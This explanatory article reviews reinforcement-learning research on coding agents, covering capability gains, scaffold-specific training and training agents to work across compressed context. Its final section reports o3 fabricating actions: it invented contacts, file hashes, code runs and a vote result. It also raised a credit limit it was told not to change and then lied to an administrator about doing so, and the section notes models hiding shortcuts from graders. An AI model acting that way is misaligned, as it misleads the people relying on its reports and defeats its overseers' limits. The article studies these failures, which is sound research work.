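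Both Kimi models had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so Pan and colleagues argue that the models' 12-point gain challenges the idea of a "post-training ceiling". But Kimi K3 without Cognition's training scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.7 Code with it. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3%, about 6 points more than Kimi K3 but less than half of Claude Fable 5.1's 55.8%. More reinforcement learning helps, but in these cases it didn't make up for a weaker starting model.

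### Whether training creates ability or draws it out

A model may fail a problem on its first try and solve it on its fiftieth. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 5% to 50%. The original model would still have a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained model would almost always do so. Training made the model find the solution more reliably, but the original model could already find it.

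Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They also found that, with enough attempts, the base models solved more problems than the trained ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. A manual check of the hardest solved questions in another set found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues concluded that training draws out what the base model can already do and narrows the range of problems it solves. But they tested problems with few steps, and suggested that longer training and interaction with an environment might give a different result.

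Later work on longer training supports part of that suggestion. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favours solutions the model already prefers, while prolonged training can reach rare ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that longer training can also do harm. They trained a small mathematics model for 20 passes over the same problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass, its score with one attempt barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most updates went to problems the model could already solve. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, its score with 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on the full set had therefore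 added some new abilities, but larger losses outweighed them in the total score. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly finds that training on hard problems can enable a model to solve new ones, but that it forgets easier ones.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether reinforcement learning expands what agents can do. Zhai and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion parameters 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved five that the original never solved and failed one that the original had solved. They conclude that reinforcement learning does expand what agents can do.

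These numbers are too small to support much. A five-to-one split could easily be chance, and a model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts about half the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the trained model gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 of the 100 questions, while a copy of the model that learned from expert demonstrations of the same training questions solved 73.

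Cursor reports that both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose during Composer 2's training. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reads this as a sign that the model was learning "new solution paths". This is weak evidence, because making existing solutions more likely also raises the best score from a few attempts. The same caution applies to the rise in Golubev and colleagues' best-of-ten scores, since Yue and colleagues' original models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

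By late 2026 researchers had narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sceptics, finding that training changes a model's final output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how much the original model limits training depends on the model, the task and the length of training.

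In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes three cases based on what the model can do before reinforcement learning. If it sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution more reliable. If it can only perform each part separately, reinforcement learning might teach it to combine them, but only if it happens to combine them correctly during training. If it can't do the parts either, it needs other training first. In tests on artificial tasks, some small models could do every part reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples was enough to get them started.

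### How much credit the base model deserves

On long tasks, making existing abilities more reliable can matter as much as creating new ones. Suppose a task has 300 steps and any mistake causes failure. A model that gets 95% of steps right would finish it about once in five million attempts (0.95^300). If training raises its per-step accuracy to 99.9%, it would finish 74% of the time. Training would not have created a new ability, since the original model could also finish the task given unlimited attempts, but it would have made success likely on a single attempt. Real agents can repair mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but resampling still becomes a poor substitute for training as tasks get longer.

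The base model doesn't deserve credit for longer runs just because it could have completed one by luck. But reinforcement learning couldn't have produced the improvement alone. A model that succeeds once in five million attempts would almost never earn a reward, so it would have to learn from shorter tasks or examples first. Golubev and colleagues used both, and removed tasks that the model never solved. Pretraining affects which rewards the model can earn, so the effect of reinforcement learning depends on it.

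The term "base model" can also be misleading in these reports. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, and Kimi K2.7 Code and Kimi K3 to act as coding agents. Their starting scores therefore include the effects of earlier post-training, and the later gains show only what additional training contributed.

### When a model learns one scaffold

Cursor trained Composer 2 with the tools and scaffold that its customers use. It ran a copy of its production servers for tools such as code search. In some training sessions, it checked tool calls more strictly than the product does, or removed certain tools, to improve the model's behaviour. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way.

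Training a model in the scaffold it will use makes sense for a product, since the model practises in the conditions it will work in. But the model then learns what each of that scaffold's tools returns and when to use it, as well as how to program. Part of the scaffold's benefit therefore depends on this training, and the model may lose some of what it gained from training when it runs in another scaffold.

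Composer 2, which Cursor trained from Kimi K2.5, scored 8.6 points higher than that model on SWE-bench Multilingual when both ran in Cursor's scaffold. It scored only 0.7 points higher than the result Kimi K2.5's developer reported. Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's scaffold than its developer reported, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2 points lower. Much of Composer 2's gain on this benchmark may therefore come from learning to work in Cursor's scaffold. The prompts may also explain some of the gap between Cursor's results and the developers', since Cursor added only a short request to solve the issue.

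On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 still scores 10.9 points above the figure Kimi K2.5's developer reported, so familiarity with the scaffold probably doesn't explain the whole gain there. The comparison lacks a score for Composer 2 in the scaffold that Kimi's developer used. If Composer 2 scored about 73% on SWE-bench Multilingual in that scaffold, training would have taught it little about this kind of task beyond how to use Cursor's tools. A score near 82% would mean that the full gain carries over to another scaffold.

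## Training a model to keep working after its context is compressed

A scaffold can summarize any model's history, but ordinary training gives the model no practice at writing such a summary or continuing from one. Suppose an agent learning to fix bugs fills its context window after 30 steps and needs another 20 to finish. Ordinary reinforcement learning ends the rollout at step 30 and typically counts it as a failure, so the model never learns from tasks that need more than one window.

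The remedy is to include compaction in the training rollouts. When the context window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Training then makes everything the model wrote, including the summary, more likely if the task succeeds and less likely if it fails, so nobody has to define a good summary in advance.

This trains the model both to write summaries and to work from them. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent only to work from summaries, and used a separate tool to write them.

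### Cursor's self-summaries

Cursor introduced "self-summarization" with its model Composer 1.5 and kept it for Composer 2. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The model works until its context reaches a set number of tokens.
2. The scaffold inserts a request to summarize the context.
3. The model thinks about what to keep in a scratch space, then writes the summary.
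4. The model returns to step 1 with the summary and a few facts about the state of the work, such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of summaries so far.

On hard tasks the model often goes through the loop several times.

Cassano and Rush compared these summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt, which was thousands of tokens long and had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. That prompt produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation" and wrote about 1,000 tokens. On hard tasks from CursorBench, self-summaries halved the error from compaction, whether the model summarized at 40,000 tokens or 80,000.

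The error from compaction is presumably the part of the score that the model loses by summarizing. Halving it matters a lot if the loss is 10 points and very little if it is 2. The comparison may also favour the trained summaries because Composer had practised working from its own short summaries and not from long ones in someone else's format. The saving in space is easier to interpret. With a 40,000-token trigger, a 5,000-token summary leaves about 35,000 tokens for new work and a 1,000-token summary leaves about 39,000, or 11% more.

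In one published example, an early version of Composer had to make the game Doom run on an emulated processor. It solved the task in 170 turns, at one point summarizing more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary lists file paths, errors with their fixes, and the remaining problem, which was that the program ended in an "abort" routine without drawing a frame. It also records that the agent had changed the emulator the user supplied, which a reviewer would want to know. It presents the idea that 4 MB of memory "may be too small" as a guess. Min and Chen's failed runs often involved summaries that stated such guesses as facts.

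### SUPO, the forerunner

Lu, Sun and colleagues had already worked out the mathematics in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (2025). Their method, SUPO, cuts a rollout into pieces at each summary. Every piece after the first starts with the original task and the latest summary, and ends with either the next summary or the final answer. They proved that the correct update for the whole rollout is the sum of the updates for its pieces, so ordinary training software can handle it. All the pieces of a rollout share one advantage, which SUPO calculates by comparing whole rollouts on the same task.

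A window of *L* tokens with up to *S* summaries gives the agent a total of L × (S + 1) tokens. The table compares SUPO with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its last row comes from a later version of the work, *Beyond the Context Window*.

| Test | Ordinary training, one window | SUPO, several windows |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | 44.5% (32,000 tokens) | 47.7% (8 × 4,000) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 39.0% (64,000) | 53.0% (3 × 64,000) |
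| SWE-bench Verified | 48.0% (32,000) | 55.0% (10 × 32,000) |

The comparison on CodeGym, in which an agent solves programming puzzles by calling functions one at a time, is the fairest because both agents had 32,000 tokens in total. SUPO's agent solved only about four more of the 128 tasks there. In the other two tests, it had three or ten times as many tokens as the other agent. On SWE-bench Verified, it made 74.9 tool calls per task, compared with 27.8 for the other agent. Some of the gain on these two tests may come simply from being able to continue, because compaction raised their scores by about 3 points before any training.

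Two sample summaries show what the training can change. The task was to count the pairs in a list of students in which the second student is taller than the first. Before training, the model wrote that it had counted 28 pairs and should compare the "remaining pairs", without recording which ones remained. After training, it wrote that the count was 41 and that the next comparison should be between students 5 and 7. The count is right for that starting point, but the summary misstates which pair was compared last.

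Lu and colleagues discarded rollouts that ran out of steps or summaries before giving an answer. Keeping these rollouts lowered the score on BrowseComp-Plus from 53% to 44%. They argue that keeping them penalizes long runs even if the summaries were good. Golubev and colleagues found that discarding unfinished rollouts caused problems, because many were stuck in loops. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The right choice probably depends on whether the unfinished rollouts contain useful work or loops.

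### How CompactionRL works

The SUPO results leave out an important case, a model trained without compaction but tested with it. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *CompactionRL*, where they trained two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion), on coding tasks.

Compaction starts when

C − |h| < T,

where *C* is the size of the window, |*h*| is the length of the history and *T* is a threshold. The windows held 64,000 tokens for Flash and 80,000 for Air, and *T* was 10,240, so the models summarized at roughly 54,000 and 70,000 tokens. The scaffold asks for the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps. It then rebuilds the context from the system prompt, the summary and the last two steps, which it keeps word for word. Each rollout can have up to three compactions.

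The model is rewarded only for completing the task, and every segment of the rollout receives that reward. Li and colleagues chose not to grade the summaries separately because a hand-designed measure might miss details that matter for continuing the task.

SUPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. CompactionRL instead trains a second model, called the value model, to estimate the likely reward from any point in a run, so different tokens can receive different amounts of credit. It also needs only one rollout per task. With SUPO, the training program has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group, and compaction makes rollout lengths vary more.

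Training each segment separately creates a problem, because the program places the final reward at the end of every segment. A summary from early in the run then looks as if success came immediately after it. CompactionRL corrects for the distance to the real outcome:

corrected advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage within the segment

Here *N* is the number of tokens the model writes in all later segments, and γλ is a discount per token, slightly below 1. If the discount is 0.9999 and the model writes another 1,000 tokens, the program multiplies the segment's advantages by 0.90. If it writes another 10,000, the factor is 0.37. Li and colleagues describe this as an approximation, since an exact calculation would prevent the program from processing the segments in parallel.

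The program also weights every token equally in the update. If it weighted every segment equally, a short summary would count as much as a long stretch of work, and rollouts with many summaries would count more than those with few.

With Air, the full method scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 59.8% before training. It scored 63.0% without the distance correction and 60.0% when every segment had equal weight. A version of SUPO scored 61.8%. If another team trained a model with compaction and saw no gain, the cause could be how it assigned credit rather than training with compaction itself.

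### A two-by-two with real results

Li and colleagues tested the models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with and without compaction. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

| Training | Flash, off | Flash, on | Air, off | Air, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.3 ± 2.7 | 50.5 ± 1.2 | 57.8 ± 2.1 | 59.8 ± 1.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.5 ± 2.5 | 48.2 ± 0.5 | 58.3 ± 0.6 | 62.5 ± 1.1 |
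| CompactionRL | | 56.0 ± 0.4 | 59.1 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 0.7 |

The first two rows compare each model before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, with compaction off and on. For Flash, compaction raises the starting model's score by 3.2 points but lowers the score by 4.3 points after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raises the score by 5.2 points with compaction off but lowers it by 2.3 with compaction on. If the separate gains added up, the two together would raise the score by 8.4 points. They raise it by only 0.9, so the interaction is −7.5 points.

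Ordinary training may have made Flash worse at writing or using summaries, because it never required the model to do either. When Li and colleagues trained Flash with compaction, it scored 56.0%, almost exactly the 55.7% expected from adding the two separate gains. Training with compaction therefore stopped the gains from cancelling each other out in Flash, but gave little or no benefit beyond their sum.

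On Air, by contrast, compaction and ordinary reinforcement learning each add more when combined. Compaction adds 2.0 points to the starting model and 4.2 after reinforcement learning, while reinforcement learning adds 0.5 points without compaction and 2.7 with it, so each gain is 2.2 points larger in combination. CompactionRL reaches 66.4%, about 6 points more than the sum of the separate gains would predict. Testing only Air would suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning and compaction work well together, even though on Flash they seem to work against each other.

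With three runs in each cell, the standard error is about 2.3 points for Flash's interaction and 1.8 for Air's. Flash's −7.5 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true value of Air's +2.2 could easily be zero. These standard errors cover only repeated runs of the same trained models on the same 200 tasks. Different tasks or another round of training could shift the results further, although Li and colleagues did repeat CompactionRL's training with two random seeds and saw similar scores.

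The last row for Air shows how much of CompactionRL's gain depends on the scaffold. Its score with compaction off comes from a separate test of the settings. Training raises Air's score by only 1.3 points with compaction off, which is well within the noise, but by 6.6 points with it on. Together, training and compaction add 8.6 points. If the developer trains the model first, training adds 1.3 of those points and compaction adds 7.3. If the developer turns compaction on first, it adds 2.0 and training adds 6.6. As in the invented example at the start, neither split is the correct one.

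Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were similar. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning and compaction separately lowered Flash's score from 14.6% to 12.4% but raised Air's from 18.0% to 23.6%. Training with compaction raised Flash's score to 20.2% and Air's to 26.2%.

### Writing summaries and working from them

To find out whether writing summaries or working from them was the skill that mattered, Li and colleagues trained versions of both models with compaction but left the summary text out of the update. These models practised working from summaries without being rewarded for writing good ones.

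On SWE-bench Verified, the models made most of the gain even when their summaries were left out of training. Compared with the starting models using compaction, Flash improved by 4.0 points instead of 5.5, and Air by 4.7 instead of 6.6. On Terminal-Bench, Air barely improved without summary training and Flash got slightly worse, so nearly all of the gain there depended on training the summaries. It isn't clear why the two benchmarks differ. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of training the summaries, because the same parameters produce the work and the summaries, and the summaries changed even when they were left out of training. They became shorter, whereas rewarded summaries became longer and more detailed.

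Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Summaries from CompactionRL averaged 3.52 and those from ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 3.30, a difference of 0.22 with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.42. With CompactionRL, the share of scores between 0 and 2 fell from 22.2% to 11.9%, so the main benefit may be fewer bad summaries. In one bad summary, the model reported a database failure as current although a later test had passed. After the compaction, the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

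A simpler experiment changed only the model that wrote the summaries. Flash did the work each time, without any of this training.

| Model writing the summary | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% |

The best summarizer raised the score by 6.5 points over the worst, although there was only about one summary per run. With it, the score was 55.5%, close to the 56.0% that Flash reached after CompactionRL, so a developer could apparently get much the same benefit by using a better summarizer. However, the summarizer is prompted for next steps, so a stronger model may also work out the cause of a bug and put the solution in the summary. The experiment can't separate this help from better memory, and Li and colleagues don't report the spread of these scores.

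### Compared with a longer window

If summaries lose information, a window large enough to hold the whole history might work better than any amount of training with compaction. Li and colleagues trained a version of Air by ordinary reinforcement learning with a 160,000-token window, then tested it and the version trained with compaction, each with and without compaction.

| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | Tested with compaction at 80,000 | Tested with a 160,000-token window |
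|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 59.5 ± 1.6 |
| Ordinary, 160,000-token window | 62.8 ± 2.8 | 64.0 ± 0.8 |
| CompactionRL, 80,000-token window | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 61.8 ± 1.5 |

The model trained with compaction scored higher with summaries than the model trained without it did with its full history. Three compactions give an agent up to 320,000 tokens in total, so this doesn't purely compare summaries with perfect memory. But with the larger window and no compaction, CompactionRL's model scored lower than the model trained under those conditions. On this benchmark, each model did best under the conditions it was trained in. Part of the benefit of training is therefore specific to one way of handling context, much as Composer 2 gained from training in Cursor's scaffold.

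The trained model tolerated smaller changes well. It scored 63.0% with a 32,000-token window and 65.3% with only one compaction allowed. Keeping no recent steps verbatim lowered the score by just 0.4 points, which suggests the summary already contained most of what the agent needed.

### RECAP: acting as if the full history were still there

A final reward doesn't show whether a failure came from a bad summary or a bad decision made afterwards. If the agent fails 100 steps after a compaction, the reward penalizes the summary even if it was excellent. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct test, which counts a summary as good if the model behaves after reading it as it would have with the full history.

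The agent continues from its summary as usual. During training, the program also calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each token if it had still had the full history. For each token, the signal is

log (probability with the full history / probability with the summary).

Suppose the full history shows that a set of tests already passed, but the summary leaves this out. If we treat the action as a single token, the model might have a 50% chance of rerunning the tests when given the summary and a 5% chance when given the full history. The signal is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, so the update discourages the unnecessary rerun. If the full history made a useful action three times as likely as the summary did, the signal would be +1.1 and the update would encourage that action. The summary itself gets a higher reward when the two sets of probabilities are closer overall. Training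 computes both the signal and the summary's reward from a rollout the agent has already completed, and it keeps the usual reward for finishing the task.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on web research and on coding.

| Training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 128,000, no compaction | 49.2 ± 0.8 | 49.8 ± 2.1 |
| Final reward only | 128,000, no compaction | 63.8 ± 3.0 | 55.5 ± 1.2 |
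| Starting model | 32,000, compaction | 40.7 ± 3.1 | 45.8 ± 1.3 |
| Final reward only | 32,000, compaction | 58.2 ± 1.5 | 46.8 ± 1.4 |
| RECAP | 32,000, compaction | 62.8 ± 3.9 | 51.1 ± 1.0 |

Training with compaction and only the final reward added 1 point on the coding tasks, while RECAP added 5.3, an advantage of 4.3 points. RECAP's advantage in web research was 4.6 points, but that result is less certain because it comes from 150 questions and varied more between the four runs.

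RECAP nearly matches the large window in web research but is still 4.4 points behind it in coding. CompactionRL's model beats the one with the larger window. The two studies differ in model size, window size and training method, so we can't tell whether trained compaction generally beats a longer window.

On the coding tasks, RECAP's two signals, one for the summary and one for the actions after it, added more together than the sum of their separate gains. The summary signal alone added 1.1 points and the action signal alone added 0.3, but together they added 4.3. In web research, the summary signal alone lowered the score by 1.5 points and made the summaries more than 50% longer.

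One weakness of RECAP is that the full history isn't always a good guide. A summary that perfectly preserves the model's behaviour would also preserve the tendency Sinha and colleagues found to repeat earlier mistakes. The reward for finishing the task should partly counteract this.

*SuffiCE* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test in the opposite order. The model writes a summary but works from the full history for a few more steps. The program then checks how likely those steps would have been with only the summary. The method also penalizes long summaries, since copying the entire history would get a perfect score. On three sets of simulated tasks, such as online shopping, it beat training on the final reward alone by 2.6 to 7.3 points. The model can also learn when every rollout fails, because some failed rollouts contain better summaries than others.

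All of this requires a capable enough starting model. *ACM* (2026) reports that on hard tasks, managing the context had a measurable effect only once a model could sustain long runs, and gives Qwen3-4B-thinking as its example. Xue and colleagues did get gains from Qwen3-4B, but on simpler tasks. After training, it completed one of them 87.6% of the time.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and later models

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens and that in internal tests it worked on tasks for more than 24 hours.

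In the same month, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 95% interval for the newer estimate ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR considered the improvement in line with the existing trend.

OpenAI's and METR's figures don't contradict each other. OpenAI's 24 hours is how long the agent ran in the longest cases the company chose to mention. Compaction can therefore keep a run going for a day, but the figure doesn't measure how often such runs succeed or how long a person would have needed for the same work. METR's figure measures tasks by how long they take people, and an agent could spend 24 hours on a task that takes a person three hours.

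METR's result is a weak test of whether training for compaction helped. The main estimate comes from METR's usual scaffold. METR also tried the model in Codex and in a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse, with Codex giving an estimated horizon of less than an hour, but METR ran them on a somewhat different set of tasks and had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold than its usual one. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. If few of the tasks need a second or third context window, even excellent compaction would barely change the estimate.

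Two longer tasks, which would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, are more relevant. METR asked the model to write a program that recommends when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game that follows a specification. The model failed all five attempts at each task, as GPT-5 had, though three of the five used an early version of the model. One attempt at the stargazing program got noticeably further than GPT-5's. Being able to continue past a full context window was evidently not enough to finish work of this length.

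OpenAI also reports higher benchmark scores than for the previous model, GPT-5.1-Codex, including 77.9% against 73.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 58.1% against 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Compaction was on in all of these tests, and the newer model also used a higher reasoning effort and had an updated base, so the scores don't isolate the effect of compaction. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how the compaction training worked or include a version trained without it.

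Training for compaction doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with every kind of summary. In Salle and colleagues' tests, only GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model from the same line, did worse when summaries became more frequent. If OpenAI trained it the same way, the decline may be partly because OpenCode's compaction differs from Codex's.

Some later developers have been more open about the method. Cursor published its approach for Composer 2 and used it again for Composer 2.5. Li and colleagues say that CompactionRL is part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. These disclosures show that the technique has moved from experiments into commercial models, but not how much it contributes there. Measuring that would take something like the six scores for GLM-4.5-Air, which cover the starting model, the model after ordinary reinforcement learning and the model after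 training with compaction, each tested with compaction off and on.

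## Fabricated actions in o3

When an agent reports steps it never took, its record contains fabricated actions, and later steps build on them. The agent can still look coherent over a long run, because anyone reading only its messages sees reports of steady progress.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fabricated actions in AI Village, a public project in which several agents, each with its own computer and memory, work towards a goal for about two hours a day. In 2025 the agents had to organize an event, and o3's job was to find a venue. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, o3 invented a budget, a phone and a list of 93 contacts. The other agents tended to believe such claims and save them to memory. All four agents then searched for the contact list for four days, although several people told them it had never existed. AI Digest, which runs the project,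 says o3 also reported hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that weren't there.

Another false report did less harm because an agent checked it. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a public vote on whether o3 should stay on as leader. o3 announced a result in its own favour without looking at the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3.

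None of this appears in the usual measures of activity. AI Digest's *o3* page lists 520 active hours and 67,353 computer actions, and both totals include the days spent looking for a list that didn't exist.

False entries compound over a long run just as other small errors do. If 1% of an agent's entries are false, a record of 30 entries has a 74% chance of being entirely true, but a record of 300 has a 5% chance.

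### What Transluce found

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, studied the behaviour in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025. Human testers and language-model agents held more than a thousand conversations with an early version of o3. Transluce then searched the transcripts with Docent, its software for finding patterns of behaviour in large transcript collections.

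The model had no tool for running code in these conversations, but in 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT. In one, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its answer.

When users challenged such claims, o3 often defended them with more fabrications. One user asked for a random prime number, and o3 said it had tested its answer with a program. The number was divisible by 3. o3 first said it had made a typing mistake, then said it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch. It said it couldn't recover the number because it had already closed the program.

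Transluce found similar false claims from o1 and o3-mini, two earlier reasoning models. In its comparison, the o-series models more often claimed to have used a code tool than OpenAI's GPT-series models did, which don't reason at length before answering.

The 71 transcripts out of more than a thousand don't show how often o3 fabricates actions in ordinary use, because these conversations were short and many were designed to provoke the behaviour. Transluce also tested an early version without the tools that OpenAI gave the released model. The released version, which AI Village used, also fabricated things. Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* quotes a user, Peter Wildeford, who complained that the model tried to "sneak fabricated info" into his email drafts.

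### False facts and false reports

News coverage of o3's honesty often focused on PersonQA, an OpenAI test of questions about people. OpenAI (2025) reported in the o3 and o4-mini system card that o3 gave false answers on this test about twice as often as o1. The last column below is 100% minus the other two, assuming both are shares of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
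| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. The table is consistent with this, since o3 seems to have declined far fewer questions than o1. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's result to its small size, because smaller models know less. On SimpleQA, a test of general facts, the difference was smaller, with hallucination rates of 51% for o3 and 44% for o1. Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of the test.

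PersonQA measures false facts, so it can't show how often o3 fabricates actions. A model that gives the wrong birthplace for someone may have learned it wrongly and have no way to check. But when a model says it ran a program, the conversation shows whether it made a tool call. A scaffold can therefore catch a fabricated action by comparing the model's claims with its log, without knowing anything about the subject.

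A model can also misreport an action it took. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. o3 raised it to 500, and when a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly pushed the model to pursue its goal, so the test does not reflect typical use, but neither a gap in knowledge nor a missing tool explains the false answer.

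### Rewards for final answers

One of several causes Transluce suggested is reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, which gives a model a reason to guess. If one of ten rollouts guesses correctly and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the formula given earlier yields an advantage of 3 for the correct guess and −0.33 for every other rollout. A rollout that admits the model can't work out the answer gets the same −0.33 as one that confidently gives a wrong answer.

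Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, makes the same argument and cites a benchmark on which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer. That average covers only two pairs of models. The reward causes this problem, so a different reward could remove it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes one that gives 1 point for either correctly answering a solvable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unsolvable one.

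This explains guessing better than it explains fabricated actions. If two rollouts give the same answer and only one falsely claims to have run code, both receive the same reward for the answer, so training would favor the false claim only if it had some other advantage. Transluce proposed that pretending to use a code tool might improve accuracy on some training tasks, perhaps because the model works through the program line by line. Training would then reinforce the pretence along with the rest of the successful rollout. This is plausible, but testing it would require access to OpenAI's training.

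### Reasoning that the grader can't see

Training could also reward false claims directly if the grader reads the model's final message but not its reasoning. Halstead and Westover argue that this happened in part of OpenAI's alignment training, where a second model scores replies without seeing the reasoning behind them. If a user asks for a particular method and the model takes a shortcut, the grader can't detect it, so a model that claims to have followed the instructions may score higher than one that admits the shortcut.

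They tested this by asking models to work through every step of a program that looks for the factors of 6,340,427, and then to say whether they had skipped any. They compared o1 with o1-preview, which they say did not go through the reinforcement learning stage of this alignment training. Across five versions of the prompt, they counted 123 lies and 3 admissions in 150 replies from o1, and 61 lies and 60 admissions in about 150 replies from o1-preview.

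The difference is large and in the direction they predicted, but the test was informal. The percentages in their post's text are much lower than those their table implies, and o1 may have had other additional training. The request was also strange because it meant trying about 2,500 possible factors by hand. Halstead and Westover suggest that a model might take it as an invitation to play along.

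### Reasoning that the model loses

Transluce also pointed out that o-series models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asks o3 how it found a number, the model can see the number but not how it got it, so it may invent a plausible explanation. This fits the difference between the two series, since GPT-series models have no separate reasoning to lose, and the way o3 added to its stories when questioned. However, it can't explain a false claim in the model's first reply, when the reasoning is still available.

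Two later studies tested how losing earlier reasoning affects models, though neither asked the models to report their actions. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the tool calls and results. Of eight open models, five changed by about 3 percentage points or less and one improved by 3.9 points. The other two fell sharply, one of them from 51.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had agents move files while obeying locks that kept changing. For a small model that reasoned before every action, keeping its earlier reasoning made little difference over 8 turns. Over 16 turns, it cut the share of attempted moves and deletions that broke the rules from 4.6% to 1.7%.

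The effect therefore depends on the model, and may be larger in longer runs. Researchers could now test it directly, because OpenAI's *Conversation state* documentation describes a setting that gives some newer models their reasoning from earlier turns. With the setting on and then off, researchers could ask those models how they reached an answer and count the false reports.

Compressing an agent's memory can cause a similar loss. Asked to create a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and made up a placeholder name and password. AI Village suspects that after its memory is compressed a few times, o3 forgets that it invented such details. Among the agents the project compared, only o3 had this habit. The compaction training described in the previous section would not necessarily correct it, because a summary can accurately preserve a detail that was false from the start.

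### Missing tools and inherited habits

OpenAI trained o3 to use tools while it reasons, but Transluce tested it without them. In training, a sentence such as "I ran the script" would usually have followed a real tool call. Without the tool, the model may write the sentence anyway.

This could explain part of what Transluce saw, but probably not all of it. o1 and o3-mini made similar claims, although OpenAI presented full tool use as a feature of o3 and o4-mini. In AI Village, o3 had a working computer and still reported hashes for missing files. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) also found that training a small model with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, without tools, made it more likely to invent tools later.

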